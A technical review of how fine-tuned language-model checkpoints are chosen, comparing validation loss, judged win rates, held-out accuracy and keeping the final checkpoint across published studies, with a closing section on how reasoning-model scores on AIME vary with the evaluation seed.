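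Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23% of DailyDialog's test examples were identical to training examples, probably because the websites that supplied the conversations shared teaching materials. T5-small, a pretrained model, scored about 34 on BLEU-2 with the original test set, but about 8 after the team removed test examples that closely matched a training example. Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model answered "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which is word for word the reply in the training data.

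Memorization also makes the score depend on when training stops. On OpenSubtitles, a collection of film dialogue with the same flaw, BLEU-2 was still rising after 1,000 epochs. Two papers had reported scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on that dataset, and Wen and colleagues thought the stopping point could explain such gaps. So most of the improvement that Csaky and colleagues saw after the loss minimum probably came from copied replies, which would also explain why the filter mattered less by then. The 2019 study included no human ratings, so it remains unclear whether the longer-trained model answers new questions better.

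### InstructGPT and LIMA

Instruction tuning raised the same issue with much larger models. A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers, using the same loss as before.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on answers written by its contractors. The model began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, yet further epochs improved both human preference ratings and scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the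 time. Contractors agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so the reward model was nearly as accurate as a second person at predicting a contractor's choice.

OpenAI picked its fine-tuned model by reward-model score on the validation set. It used the same rule for two rival models, which it had fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks, so neither side benefited from a better selection method. The human ratings are stronger evidence that quality rose after the loss minimum, because the model under test can score well by exploiting errors in the reward model.

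Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found the same pattern with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, both perplexity on held-out text and the judged quality of the model's answers rose. They therefore chose a checkpoint between epochs 5 and 10 by hand, looking at answers to 50 held-out prompts instead of perplexity. In the final test on 300 other prompts, people rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. That figure is for a checkpoint that another team might not choose, since two readers of the same 50 answers may well prefer different epochs.

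### Win rates and answer length

Choosing by hand does not scale, so many teams now use a strong language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, the model under test and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

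Such judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself with different prompts. The model's win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

They corrected for this with a regression. For each instruction $x$, it predicts the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ from three terms:

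$$q = \text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's overall strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi$ is how strongly difficulty affects the model. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh flattens out, which limits the credit for extra length. To get the length-controlled win rate, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

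With length control, the baseline model's scores under the two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The evidence for that rise is suggestive at best ($p = 0.07$), but the reduced sensitivity to length is much clearer.

Length control does not completely remove the effect of length on win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length requested in the prompt. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points to a possible cause. AlpacaEval's length-control regression can separate length from quality only if a model's answers vary in length, and AlpacaEval does not check that they do. A gap of a few points between two length-controlled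 win rates may therefore still come from length.

### Fifteen checkpoints of one run

In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) published the loss and win rate for every epoch of a training run. To generate training data automatically, they had GPT-4 Turbo list skills needed to follow instructions, then write questions and answers that each combine a random pair of those skills. For this run, they drew the skills from existing datasets and fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs.

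They kept 100 examples out of training. After each epoch the model answered these questions, and the AlpacaEval judge compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They reported the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate. This rule selects checkpoints by what they cared about, a judge's view of whole answers, and leaves the 805 AlpacaEval instructions for the final score. Judging all 15 checkpoints took only 1,500 comparisons, a little under twice as many as one AlpacaEval run.

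| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on 100 held-out questions (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

Validation loss was lowest at epoch 2, at 1.18, and that checkpoint won 16.5% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons. The team's selection rule chose epoch 11, where the loss was 2.19 and the length-controlled win rate was 29.77%. Longer answers explain only a small part of the difference, since the win rate rose by 15.9 points without length control and by 13.3 points with it.

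Selecting checkpoints by held-out win rate clearly worked better than selecting by validation loss, but only because it avoided the first few epochs. Across the nine checkpoints from epoch 7 onward, the AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 28.1% to 30.8% and averaged 29.7%. The checkpoint chosen by held-out win rate scored 29.8%, about 0.1 points higher than a random pick from these nine would score on average. The final checkpoint scored a point higher than the chosen one.

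The held-out score of 52.8% at epoch 11 is a good example of selection bias. The nine checkpoints from epoch 7 onward averaged 44.3% on the held-out questions, and epoch 11's immediate neighbors scored 39.5% and 42.8%. A win rate from 100 independent yes-or-no judgments has a standard error of up to 5 points. At that upper limit, the best of nine equally good checkpoints would score about 7 points above their average by luck, and epoch 11 scored 8.5 points above. Kaur and colleagues avoided the worst of this bias by reporting AlpacaEval scores instead of the held-out score used to choose the checkpoint.

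They also checked whether the judge favored text from a related model, since GPT-4 Turbo had written the training answers and a GPT-4 model graded the results. They repeated the grading of their selected models with Claude 3 Opus, which comes from a different company. Claude gave the 4,000-example model 44.2%, compared with 29.8% from GPT-4, so GPT-4's score was not unusually high. But the two judges ranked the training-set sizes differently. GPT-4 scored the 2,000-example model above the 4,000-example one, by 31.6% to 29.8%, while Claude scored the 4,000-example model higher, by 44.2% to 38.3%. The check did not cover the choice of 15 epochs, although a 13-point gain is much harder to attribute to one judge's preferences.

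### Evidence that lower loss means better answers

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The three work at Baseten, which serves AI models for other businesses, and their data come from four customer tasks concerning security findings, leasing, customer support and documentation. For each task, Baseten and the customer had built an automatic evaluation with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

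They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on 5,000 examples of each task for one epoch. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and trained each model with both full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This gave 224 runs, and they excluded four that had diverged. They then computed each run's loss and judged score on the same 200 test examples.

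When the model, dataset and training method were fixed, runs with a lower loss tended to get a higher judged score. The rank correlation was −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA and −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. The correlation was negative in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that choosing runs by loss is sound when all three are fixed.

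The conclusion is well supported for weeding out bad settings but less so for choosing among good ones. The grid included learning rates far from the best value. Poor settings both raise the loss and worsen the answers, which strengthens the correlation between loss and answer quality, just as the early checkpoints of a translation run strengthen the correlation between loss and BLEU. In the two exceptions, where the correlation was close to zero, eight runs had nearly the same loss.

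Loss was a poor guide to output quality across model families. The team compared nine models before fine-tuning, six from Qwen and three from Llama. Within each family, models with a lower loss scored better on every dataset, but with the families pooled, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got lower scores from the judges. The sample is small, but the result matches findings in translation, where loss also failed to predict quality across model types.

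The same paper also compares training for one, two, four and eight epochs, and the loss and the judged score again diverge. In every case the loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The paper's descriptions of the judged score are slightly inconsistent. One passage says that it "holds or rises through eight epochs", and warns against stopping early on the loss alone. Another says that it "does not improve" past about two epochs. Both are compatible with a score that stays roughly level and rises in some cases, and neither describes the score falling as the loss rises.

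Longer training sometimes made models worse at following instructions, which the task judges missed. The team also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. When Qwen was fully fine-tuned on the support task, its accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Accuracy fell with more epochs in about half of the cases, mostly on tasks that depend heavily on instructions. The team therefore recommends about two epochs and, where possible, more examples instead of more passes. In all 12 comparisons, training once on 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than training twice on 5,000.

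### Why the findings differ

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kaur and colleagues compared checkpoints from different epochs, while the correlations of −0.38 to −0.88 were computed across one-epoch runs that differ in learning rate and batch size. After a single epoch, a high loss mostly means that the model has learned too little or that training became unstable, and both make its answers worse.

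Repeated passes over the training data can instead raise validation loss by making the model overconfident, as it memorizes the wording of its training answers. No study here tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that, with the same data and judges, loss tracked output quality across settings but not across epochs.

That comparison also helps answer the objection that their evaluation is circular. To produce the training data, a model drafted an answer, the task's evaluation identified what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluation later scored the fine-tuned models. A model with a low loss gives high probability to answers the judge has already approved, so some agreement between loss and score is built in. They acknowledge that the judge is not independent of the training data, and added IFEval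 for that reason. The overlap may well inflate their correlations, but it cannot fully explain why the findings differ, because it was also present in their epoch experiment, where the loss rose and the judged score did not fall. Kaur and colleagues' training answers also came from a close relative of their judge, and the loss was still misleading.

The kind of data probably matters too. A support ticket or a list of security findings leaves little room for different good answers, and filtering every answer through one evaluation makes the examples consistent. The questions in the Kaur study were open-ended, so a reply could differ from GPT-4 Turbo's in almost every word and still win the comparison. The loss on GPT-4 Turbo's wording is therefore a weaker sign of quality there.

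After the loss minimum, the win rate nearly doubled in the Kaur study, but the judged score changed little in the Baseten study. This disagreement may be partly because the two studies trained their epoch-2 models differently. O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate run for each number of epochs, and each run lowered its learning rate in the usual way before it ended. Kaur and colleagues took their epoch-2 checkpoint from the middle of a 15-epoch run, when the learning rate was still close to its peak. That model had also received only about 125 updates, since 4,000 examples in batches of 64 make 63 updates per epoch. A full fine-tuning run at Baseten with batches of 16 makes more than 300 updates in one epoch, at a learning rate about 15 times as high. Kaur's epoch-2 checkpoint may have had too little training to change how the model answers, even though its loss had already reached its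 minimum.

O'Neill and colleagues found some evidence that the learning-rate schedule matters in itself. They trained Qwen on the support task for eight epochs with a constant learning rate and got almost the same loss as with a falling one (0.13 against 0.14). But IFEval accuracy was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the falling one, and the constant rate also gave a lower task score. This was a single run, but anyone comparing only the losses would have missed these differences.

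### When more training follows

Validation loss becomes more useful when fine-tuning is only a first stage. Developers of reasoning models often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each answer that a program can verify as correct. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models through both stages and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

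More epochs of fine-tuning kept raising the score before reinforcement learning, but often did not raise the score after it. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score before reinforcement learning improved for up to four epochs, while the score after it levelled off at two. With a Qwen3 model, fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. Among Llama models, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it.

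The validation loss gave information about a model that its fine-tuned score did not. The loss rose with the number of epochs, eventually sharply, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that heavy repetition of the training data narrows the range of solutions a model will try, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to learn from. They recommend discarding any fine-tuned model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another. This rule does not settle the common case in which longer training raises both the score and the loss. For that case they propose a second predictor, the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, which takes much more computing time than the loss but far less than a full round of reinforcement learning.

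## Seventy-five fine-tuning runs: does choosing a checkpoint beat keeping the last one?

Studies of instruction tuning usually compare a new way of choosing a checkpoint with choosing by validation loss. Keeping the final checkpoint is simpler because it requires no selection. Kaur and colleagues published enough scores to compare their chosen checkpoint with the final one for one run, and the final checkpoint scored a point higher. Chang and colleagues compared choosing a checkpoint with keeping the last one across 75 runs.

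### The runs and the selection rules

All 75 runs are supervised fine-tuning on questions with worked answers. They cover 24 configurations, each a combination of model, task, training length and fine-tuning method. Nearly every configuration has three runs with different training seeds. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Sixty runs used mathematics problems and 15 used commonsense questions, each with about 2,700 training examples.

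Most runs made about 250 updates, or three passes over the data, and the longest made 756. Chang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 updates and another at the end, so each run has 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from. Every checkpoint answered the test questions by greedy decoding, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. The mathematics tests were GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH-500. The commonsense test combined 500 questions from each of eight collections.

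The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. This overstates what a team could gain by choosing a checkpoint, because the worst one is probably an early one that nobody would keep, and part of the best one's lead is luck with the test questions.

Chang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing, all of which use validation examples kept apart from the training and test data:

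- **Lowest loss** keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
- **Generated accuracy** has every checkpoint answer the validation questions and keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- **Checkpoint agreement** also has every checkpoint answer the questions, but needs no answer key. It treats the most common answer to each question as the right one and keeps the checkpoint that gives it most often.

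Written out, the agreement score of checkpoint $t$ on $n$ questions is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t(x) = a^*(x)\right]$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the checkpoint's answer to question $x$, $a^*(x)$ is the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If seven of eleven checkpoints answer 42, three answer 40 and one answers 36, then 42 counts as right whether or not it is. The rule works only as far as the majority tends to be right.

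### Three separate gains

Suppose a run's final checkpoint and its checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy both score 70.0% on the test, while the checkpoint with the lowest loss scores 69.3%. A paper that compares only the two selection rules can truthfully report that choosing by accuracy gains 0.7 points over choosing by loss. But a reader who always keeps the final checkpoint would gain nothing by switching to choosing by accuracy.

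Chang and colleagues therefore measured three gains separately. Let $A(r,n)$ be the test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule $r$ chooses with $n$ validation examples, and $A_{\text{final}}$ the accuracy of the final checkpoint. Then

$$G_r(n) = A(r,n) - A_{\text{final}}, \qquad H_r(n) = G_r(n) - G_{\text{loss}}(n), \qquad D_r = G_r(\text{all}) - G_r(32)$$

$G$ is the gain over the final checkpoint, $H$ is the gain over choosing by loss on the same validation examples, and $D$ is the gain from using all the validation examples instead of 32. A rule can have a positive $H$ and a positive $D$ while $G$ is zero or negative.

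The study contains several analyses of overlapping sets of runs. The table gives the results with the largest available validation set, in percentage points.

| Analysis | Runs (configurations) | Lowest loss vs. final | Generated accuracy vs. lowest loss | Generated accuracy vs. final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 75 (24) | −0.76 [−1.32, −0.22] | – | – |
| Mathematics runs | 60 (19) | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] | +0.71 [+0.25, +1.22] | +0.01 [−0.33, +0.35] |
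| Grid plus two more configurations | 81 (26) | – | +0.74 [+0.38, +1.14] | −0.01 [−0.27, +0.24] |
| New commonsense runs | 12 (4) | −0.96 [−1.38, −0.26] | +1.05 [+0.47, +1.39] | +0.09 [−0.06, +0.22] |
| Larger GSM8K validation set | 12 (4) | −0.10 [−0.97, +1.36] | +0.45 [−0.10, +1.00] | +0.35 [−0.36, +1.34] |

The brackets are 95% intervals. To get them, Chang and colleagues drew configurations at random with replacement, recomputed the average gain, repeated this 20,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They kept all seeds of a configuration together because runs of the same configuration tend to behave alike, and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

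Over the 75 runs, choosing a checkpoint by loss scored 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. In the 60 mathematics runs, choosing by generated accuracy beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01. Choosing by checkpoint agreement, which doesn't use correct answers, did slightly better in the same runs, with gains of 0.85 points over choosing by loss and 0.15 [−0.08, +0.37] over the final checkpoint.

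The interval from −0.33 to +0.35 is compatible with either a small average benefit or a small average harm from choosing a checkpoint, but it makes an average benefit of a full point very unlikely in these configurations. Choosing by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 configurations and hurt in 10, and the study offers no way to tell in advance whether it will help in a new one.

In the 48 GSM8K runs of the 81-run analysis, checkpoint agreement beat the final checkpoint by 0.25 points (interval +0.03 to +0.47). Of the six such comparisons (two generation-based rules on three kinds of task), only this one had an interval that excluded zero. Even if there were no real differences, at least one of six independent intervals would exclude zero about a quarter of the time, and Chang and colleagues treat these breakdowns as descriptive.

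### Why more validation data helped

The 60 mathematics runs also show how each rule's choice changes with the number of validation examples. The figures below are gains over the final checkpoint, in points. "All" means 305 to 313 examples.

| Validation examples | Lowest loss | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.75 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
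| 128 | −0.72 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 256 | −0.69 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| All | −0.70 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

Using all the examples instead of 32 improved accuracy selection by 0.32 points [+0.10, +0.56] and agreement selection by 0.29 [+0.11, +0.50], but changed loss selection by only 0.05 [−0.05, +0.14]. Loss and accuracy probably fail for different reasons. A worked solution contains many tokens, so even 32 solutions give a fairly stable loss, but that loss consistently favors weaker checkpoints. Accuracy measures the right thing, but each question gives only one yes-or-no result.

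A validation set of a few hundred yes-or-no results cannot reliably identify the best late checkpoint of a run if the checkpoints truly differ by a few tenths of a point. Suppose that exactly one of two late checkpoints is right on 10% of questions. The standard error of the measured difference between them is then roughly $\sqrt{0.1/n}$ for $n$ questions, which is 5.6 points with 32 questions, 1.8 with 305 and 1.0 with 1,024.

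Companies sometimes choose checkpoints with far fewer questions. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the developers compared neighboring checkpoints of two reinforcement-learning runs on a 19-item test, where each item is worth about five percentage points. Both shipped models had the highest score in their run. Each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that scored 18 or 19. The test is good evidence that these checkpoints were better than the ones that scored 14, but it provides very little evidence about which of them was best.

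Chang and colleagues checked whether the details of their set-up produced the pattern. Some validation examples were rewordings of the same source question, so they repeated the analysis with one version of each. The gain from more data fell to 0.22 points but its interval stayed above zero, and the gain over the final checkpoint was −0.09. They also tried keeping only every second, third or fourth checkpoint, plus the last. Selecting by loss still scored 0.84, 0.77 and 0.57 points below the final checkpoint, respectively.

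*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), an independent study, reports similar results for a different kind of model: small language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, fine-tuned on transcripts of a larger model doing the same. The researchers scored every epoch's checkpoint on 3,000 held-out questions. Validation loss usually reached its minimum after one epoch, while the success rate kept rising for several more. They calculated that choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

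Their published table for the basic method covers 12 runs of three, five or seven epochs. The final checkpoint was the best or tied for best in six of them. In the other six it was 0.1 to 1.2 points behind the best, and the average shortfall over all 12 was about 0.3 points. That average overstates the benefit of choosing a checkpoint, because the same questions were used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its lead.

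### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

Chang and colleagues measured how much such a lead shrinks on new questions. The method is to split the test questions, and it works on any run whose checkpoints have all answered the same test:

1. Divide the test questions at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half A.
3. Compute its lead over the final checkpoint on half A, the half that picked it.
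4. Compute the same checkpoint's lead over the final checkpoint on half B.
5. Swap the halves and repeat, then do the whole procedure for 200 random splits and average the results for the run.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same two checkpoints and the same number of questions. They differ only in whether the questions were used to choose a checkpoint.

Over the 75 runs, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points [+0.92, +1.80] on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points [−0.22, +0.34] on the other half. The difference between the two leads was 1.29 points [+1.01, +1.59] after rounding, so nearly all of the apparent gain was selection bias. When checkpoint agreement was used to choose, the lead fell from 0.28 to −0.03 points. A smaller drop is expected here because this rule never uses the answers.

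Another result in the paper fits this reading. When Chang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on the full, unsplit test sets, it led the final checkpoint by 0.97 points. Doubling the number of questions should shrink a lead that comes purely from luck by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 1.33 to 0.94, but would not shrink a real advantage.

A team that picks its checkpoint on the test set and compares it with a baseline's final checkpoint can expect an unearned lead of about a point on tests of this size. The bias can also work against a team. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that if developers later update the chosen checkpoint and compare the new score with the old, inflated one, the update looks worse than it is.

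The size of the bias depends on how similar the checkpoints are. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the researchers divided 100 prompts in half 200 times to choose among eight checkpoints. In six of seven settings, the step chosen most often was the one they had already used for their main results, and they found that scoring on all 100 prompts did not inflate the reported rates. One likely reason is that some of those checkpoints were clearly better than others, so the same one came out best whichever half was used to choose. In the mathematics runs, the leading checkpoints were probably much closer in performance.

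### New runs with the rules fixed in advance

Most of Chang and colleagues' analyses reuse existing runs, so they could have noticed a pattern first and built the analysis around it. For the commonsense replication, they fixed the whole procedure before training. They trained 12 new runs, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with two LoRA sizes and three seeds for each combination. They chose checkpoints using up to 1,024 validation questions and recorded the choices before scoring any checkpoints on 4,000 separate test questions.

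The results followed the same pattern as before. Using 1,024 questions instead of 32 improved accuracy selection by 0.87 points [+0.55, +1.32] and agreement by 0.27 [+0.17, +0.37]. Accuracy selection beat loss selection by 1.05 points and the final checkpoint by only 0.09 [−0.06, +0.22].

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because nobody could adjust the procedure after seeing the outcome. It is not a fully independent replication, since earlier commonsense runs had used the same two base models. The intervals are also crude. Drawing four configurations with replacement gives only 35 different combinations, so the 20,000 random draws produce at most 35 different averages. Chang and colleagues also resampled the test questions along with the configurations, and the gains from more data and the gains over loss selection stayed above zero.

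*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint after every reinforcement-learning update and always kept the one with the highest accuracy on a newly generated set of questions that shared no items with the four test benchmarks. Fixing this rule in advance prevents anyone from picking a checkpoint by hand, but showing that the selection was worthwhile also requires the final checkpoint's score.

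The larger GSM8K analysis comes closest to showing a benefit from choosing a checkpoint. Chang and colleagues used 12 existing runs and a new validation set of 1,024 distinct questions. Compared with keeping the final checkpoint, selecting by accuracy changed the result by −0.06 points with 32 validation questions, +0.06 with 128, +0.27 with 512 and +0.35 with all 1,024. The last figure has an interval of −0.36 to +1.34, so it could be noise. Choosing may also start to help once the validation set is large enough, but four configurations are too few to tell. Selecting by loss was only 0.10 points behind the final checkpoint in these runs, so it does not always do much worse.

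### Where the final checkpoint is a poor choice

The study covers small training sets and mostly mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. No one has shown that its results hold for training sets of hundreds of thousands of examples or for open-ended replies, where Kaur and colleagues saw the win rate nearly double after the loss reached its minimum.

The quality of the final checkpoint also depends on the training schedule. In all of the original configurations, the learning rate rose briefly and then fell linearly for the rest of training. The last updates are therefore small, and the model has time to settle before the final checkpoint. A run stopped midway, while the learning rate is still high, may end on a much worse checkpoint. Even a team that always keeps the final checkpoint must choose how long to train. If it tries several lengths and reports the best,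 it is also selecting among checkpoints.

Longer training can worsen something that the main score does not measure. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding assistant has to read, trained to imitate a larger model's shortened versions. The final checkpoint matched the larger model's wording best on 100 held-out examples, by chrF and another overlap score. But it also compressed the text least, keeping 25.0% where the larger model kept 16.2%. The developers released the checkpoint from step 2,000, the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. They acknowledged that a reader relying on the published scores would choose step 2,200, but called steps 2,000 to 2,400 nearly equivalent on those scores.

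A model that will be trained further needs a different test. When developers fine-tune a model and then train it on human preferences, the second stage starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint and also uses it as a reference to limit drift. *Select Before Use*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, found that which checkpoint is used substantially affects the finished model, and that the one with the lowest validation loss is often a poor choice. Chang and colleagues measured only the checkpoint's own accuracy, so their results don't show whether the final checkpoint would be better for this purpose.

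### When the same score also stops the run

All the runs so far went to their planned end, and any checkpoint selection happened afterwards. With early stopping, the validation score is used both to choose a checkpoint and to decide when training ends, which determines which checkpoints exist. *Don't stop me now* tested whether a score that works well for one of these purposes also works well for the other.

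They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories rather than generate text. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on two image collections. For each run they recorded several validation scores at every epoch. They used each score both to choose a checkpoint from the full run and to stop training after 20 epochs without improvement.

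They measured each choice by its relative gap, how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score of any checkpoint in the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap on the tabular data, so 95% of cases had a gap of this size or smaller. The networks trained on the usual classification loss. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that weights rare and common categories equally, and MCC is a correlation between the predicted and true categories.

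| Test metric | Choose afterwards, by loss | Choose afterwards, by the metric | Early stopping, by loss | Early stopping, by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.312 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.434 |
| MCC | 0.165 | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.324 |

When training ran to the end, choosing checkpoints by the metric itself gave smaller gaps than choosing by loss. With early stopping, choosing by loss gave smaller gaps for all three metrics. The macro-F1 gap grew from 17% to 43% when choosing by the metric but barely changed when choosing by loss.

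This is probably because a metric such as accuracy changes only when a prediction goes from wrong to right, so on a small validation set it can stay flat for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling.

The reversal did not occur everywhere. For image networks trained with the usual loss, the metric rule's accuracy gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.030, far below the loss rule's 0.183. The most extreme result came from image networks trained with a loss less sensitive to mislabeled examples, where the metric rule's macro-F1 gap was 0.037 when training ran to the end and 0.972 with early stopping. In the worst of those runs, training stopped before the network had learned much.

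The gaps are somewhat too large. The best test score of any checkpoint is partly due to luck, as the split-half test showed, so even a perfect selection rule would seem to fall short of it. Both procedures are measured against the same best score, though, so this cannot explain why the order changed.

The experiments include no transformers and no language tasks, so the ranking of the rules should not be carried over to text generation. It would probably be wrong there about loss, which was the safer stopping signal on tabular data but would have ended training too early in the Wikipedia-search runs. A fixed training length avoids that problem, and the results from Chang and colleagues suggest it has little downside.

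The reason for the reversal is more likely to carry over, because BLEU and exact-match accuracy also fluctuate on small validation sets. *Don't stop me now* suggests, as future work, using one score to stop training and another to choose the checkpoint, as the Edinburgh translation team did in 2017.

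## Reasoning models re-scored with repeated evaluation seeds

The models in Chang's study used greedy decoding, so each checkpoint had essentially one score. Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, usually sample their tokens, so the same trained model's score varies with the evaluation seed. In 2025 a group in Tübingen measured this variation and used the result to re-score a series of published models.

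### Small models and a 30-problem exam

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and several smaller models fine-tuned on R1's worked solutions. The smallest, R1-Distill-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, so a university lab can afford to train it further. Several teams trained it with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems, and reported large gains on AIME'24.

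The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high scorers on an earlier national test. The 2024 edition has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. Each of the 30 problems is worth about 3.3 percentage points. Teams report Pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, often averaged over several runs through the exam.

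*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) first lists how the developers of 21 open models scored them. The number of passes ranged from 1 to 64. The developers used seven different scoring programs as well as their own code, and some sampled while others decoded greedily. Reported scores could therefore differ for many reasons besides the training method.

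### Twenty passes through the same exam

The evaluation covered nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, and scored each with 20 seeds. The type of GPU, the software and the sampling settings stayed the same, so only the random draws changed. The tests were AIME'24, the 40 problems of AMC'23 (an easier contest) and MATH-500.

The paper is inconsistent about how much scores varied between seeds. Its text reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, while the plot's caption reports a variation of "upto 15%" on AIME'24. The 15 is almost certainly the gap between the lowest and highest scores. An appendix lists the variance of single passes for three 1.5B models, which gives standard deviations of 5.2 to 6.3 points on AIME'24. The highest and lowest of 20 normally distributed scores are on average 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 15 points would fit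 a standard deviation of about 4.

A simple binomial calculation gives a larger figure. If a model had a 30% chance on every problem, its score on 30 problems would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or 8.4 points. The measured spread is smaller because some problems are much easier than others. A model that always solves the same nine problems and never the other 21 scores exactly 30% every time. If $p_i$ is the model's chance on problem $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average chance, the variance between passes is

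$$\frac{1}{30^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{30}$$

The binomial figure is still useful because it also includes luck in which problems the examiners set. If the spread between passes is 5 points, the remaining variance is $8.4^2 - 5^2$, a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A model's true average would vary by roughly this much between 30-problem exams of the same difficulty, and running more evaluation seeds does not reduce this variation. When two models are compared on one exam, part of the luck in problem selection cancels because both answer the same problems.

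### Sampling settings, machines and prompts

Two settings control the random draws. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

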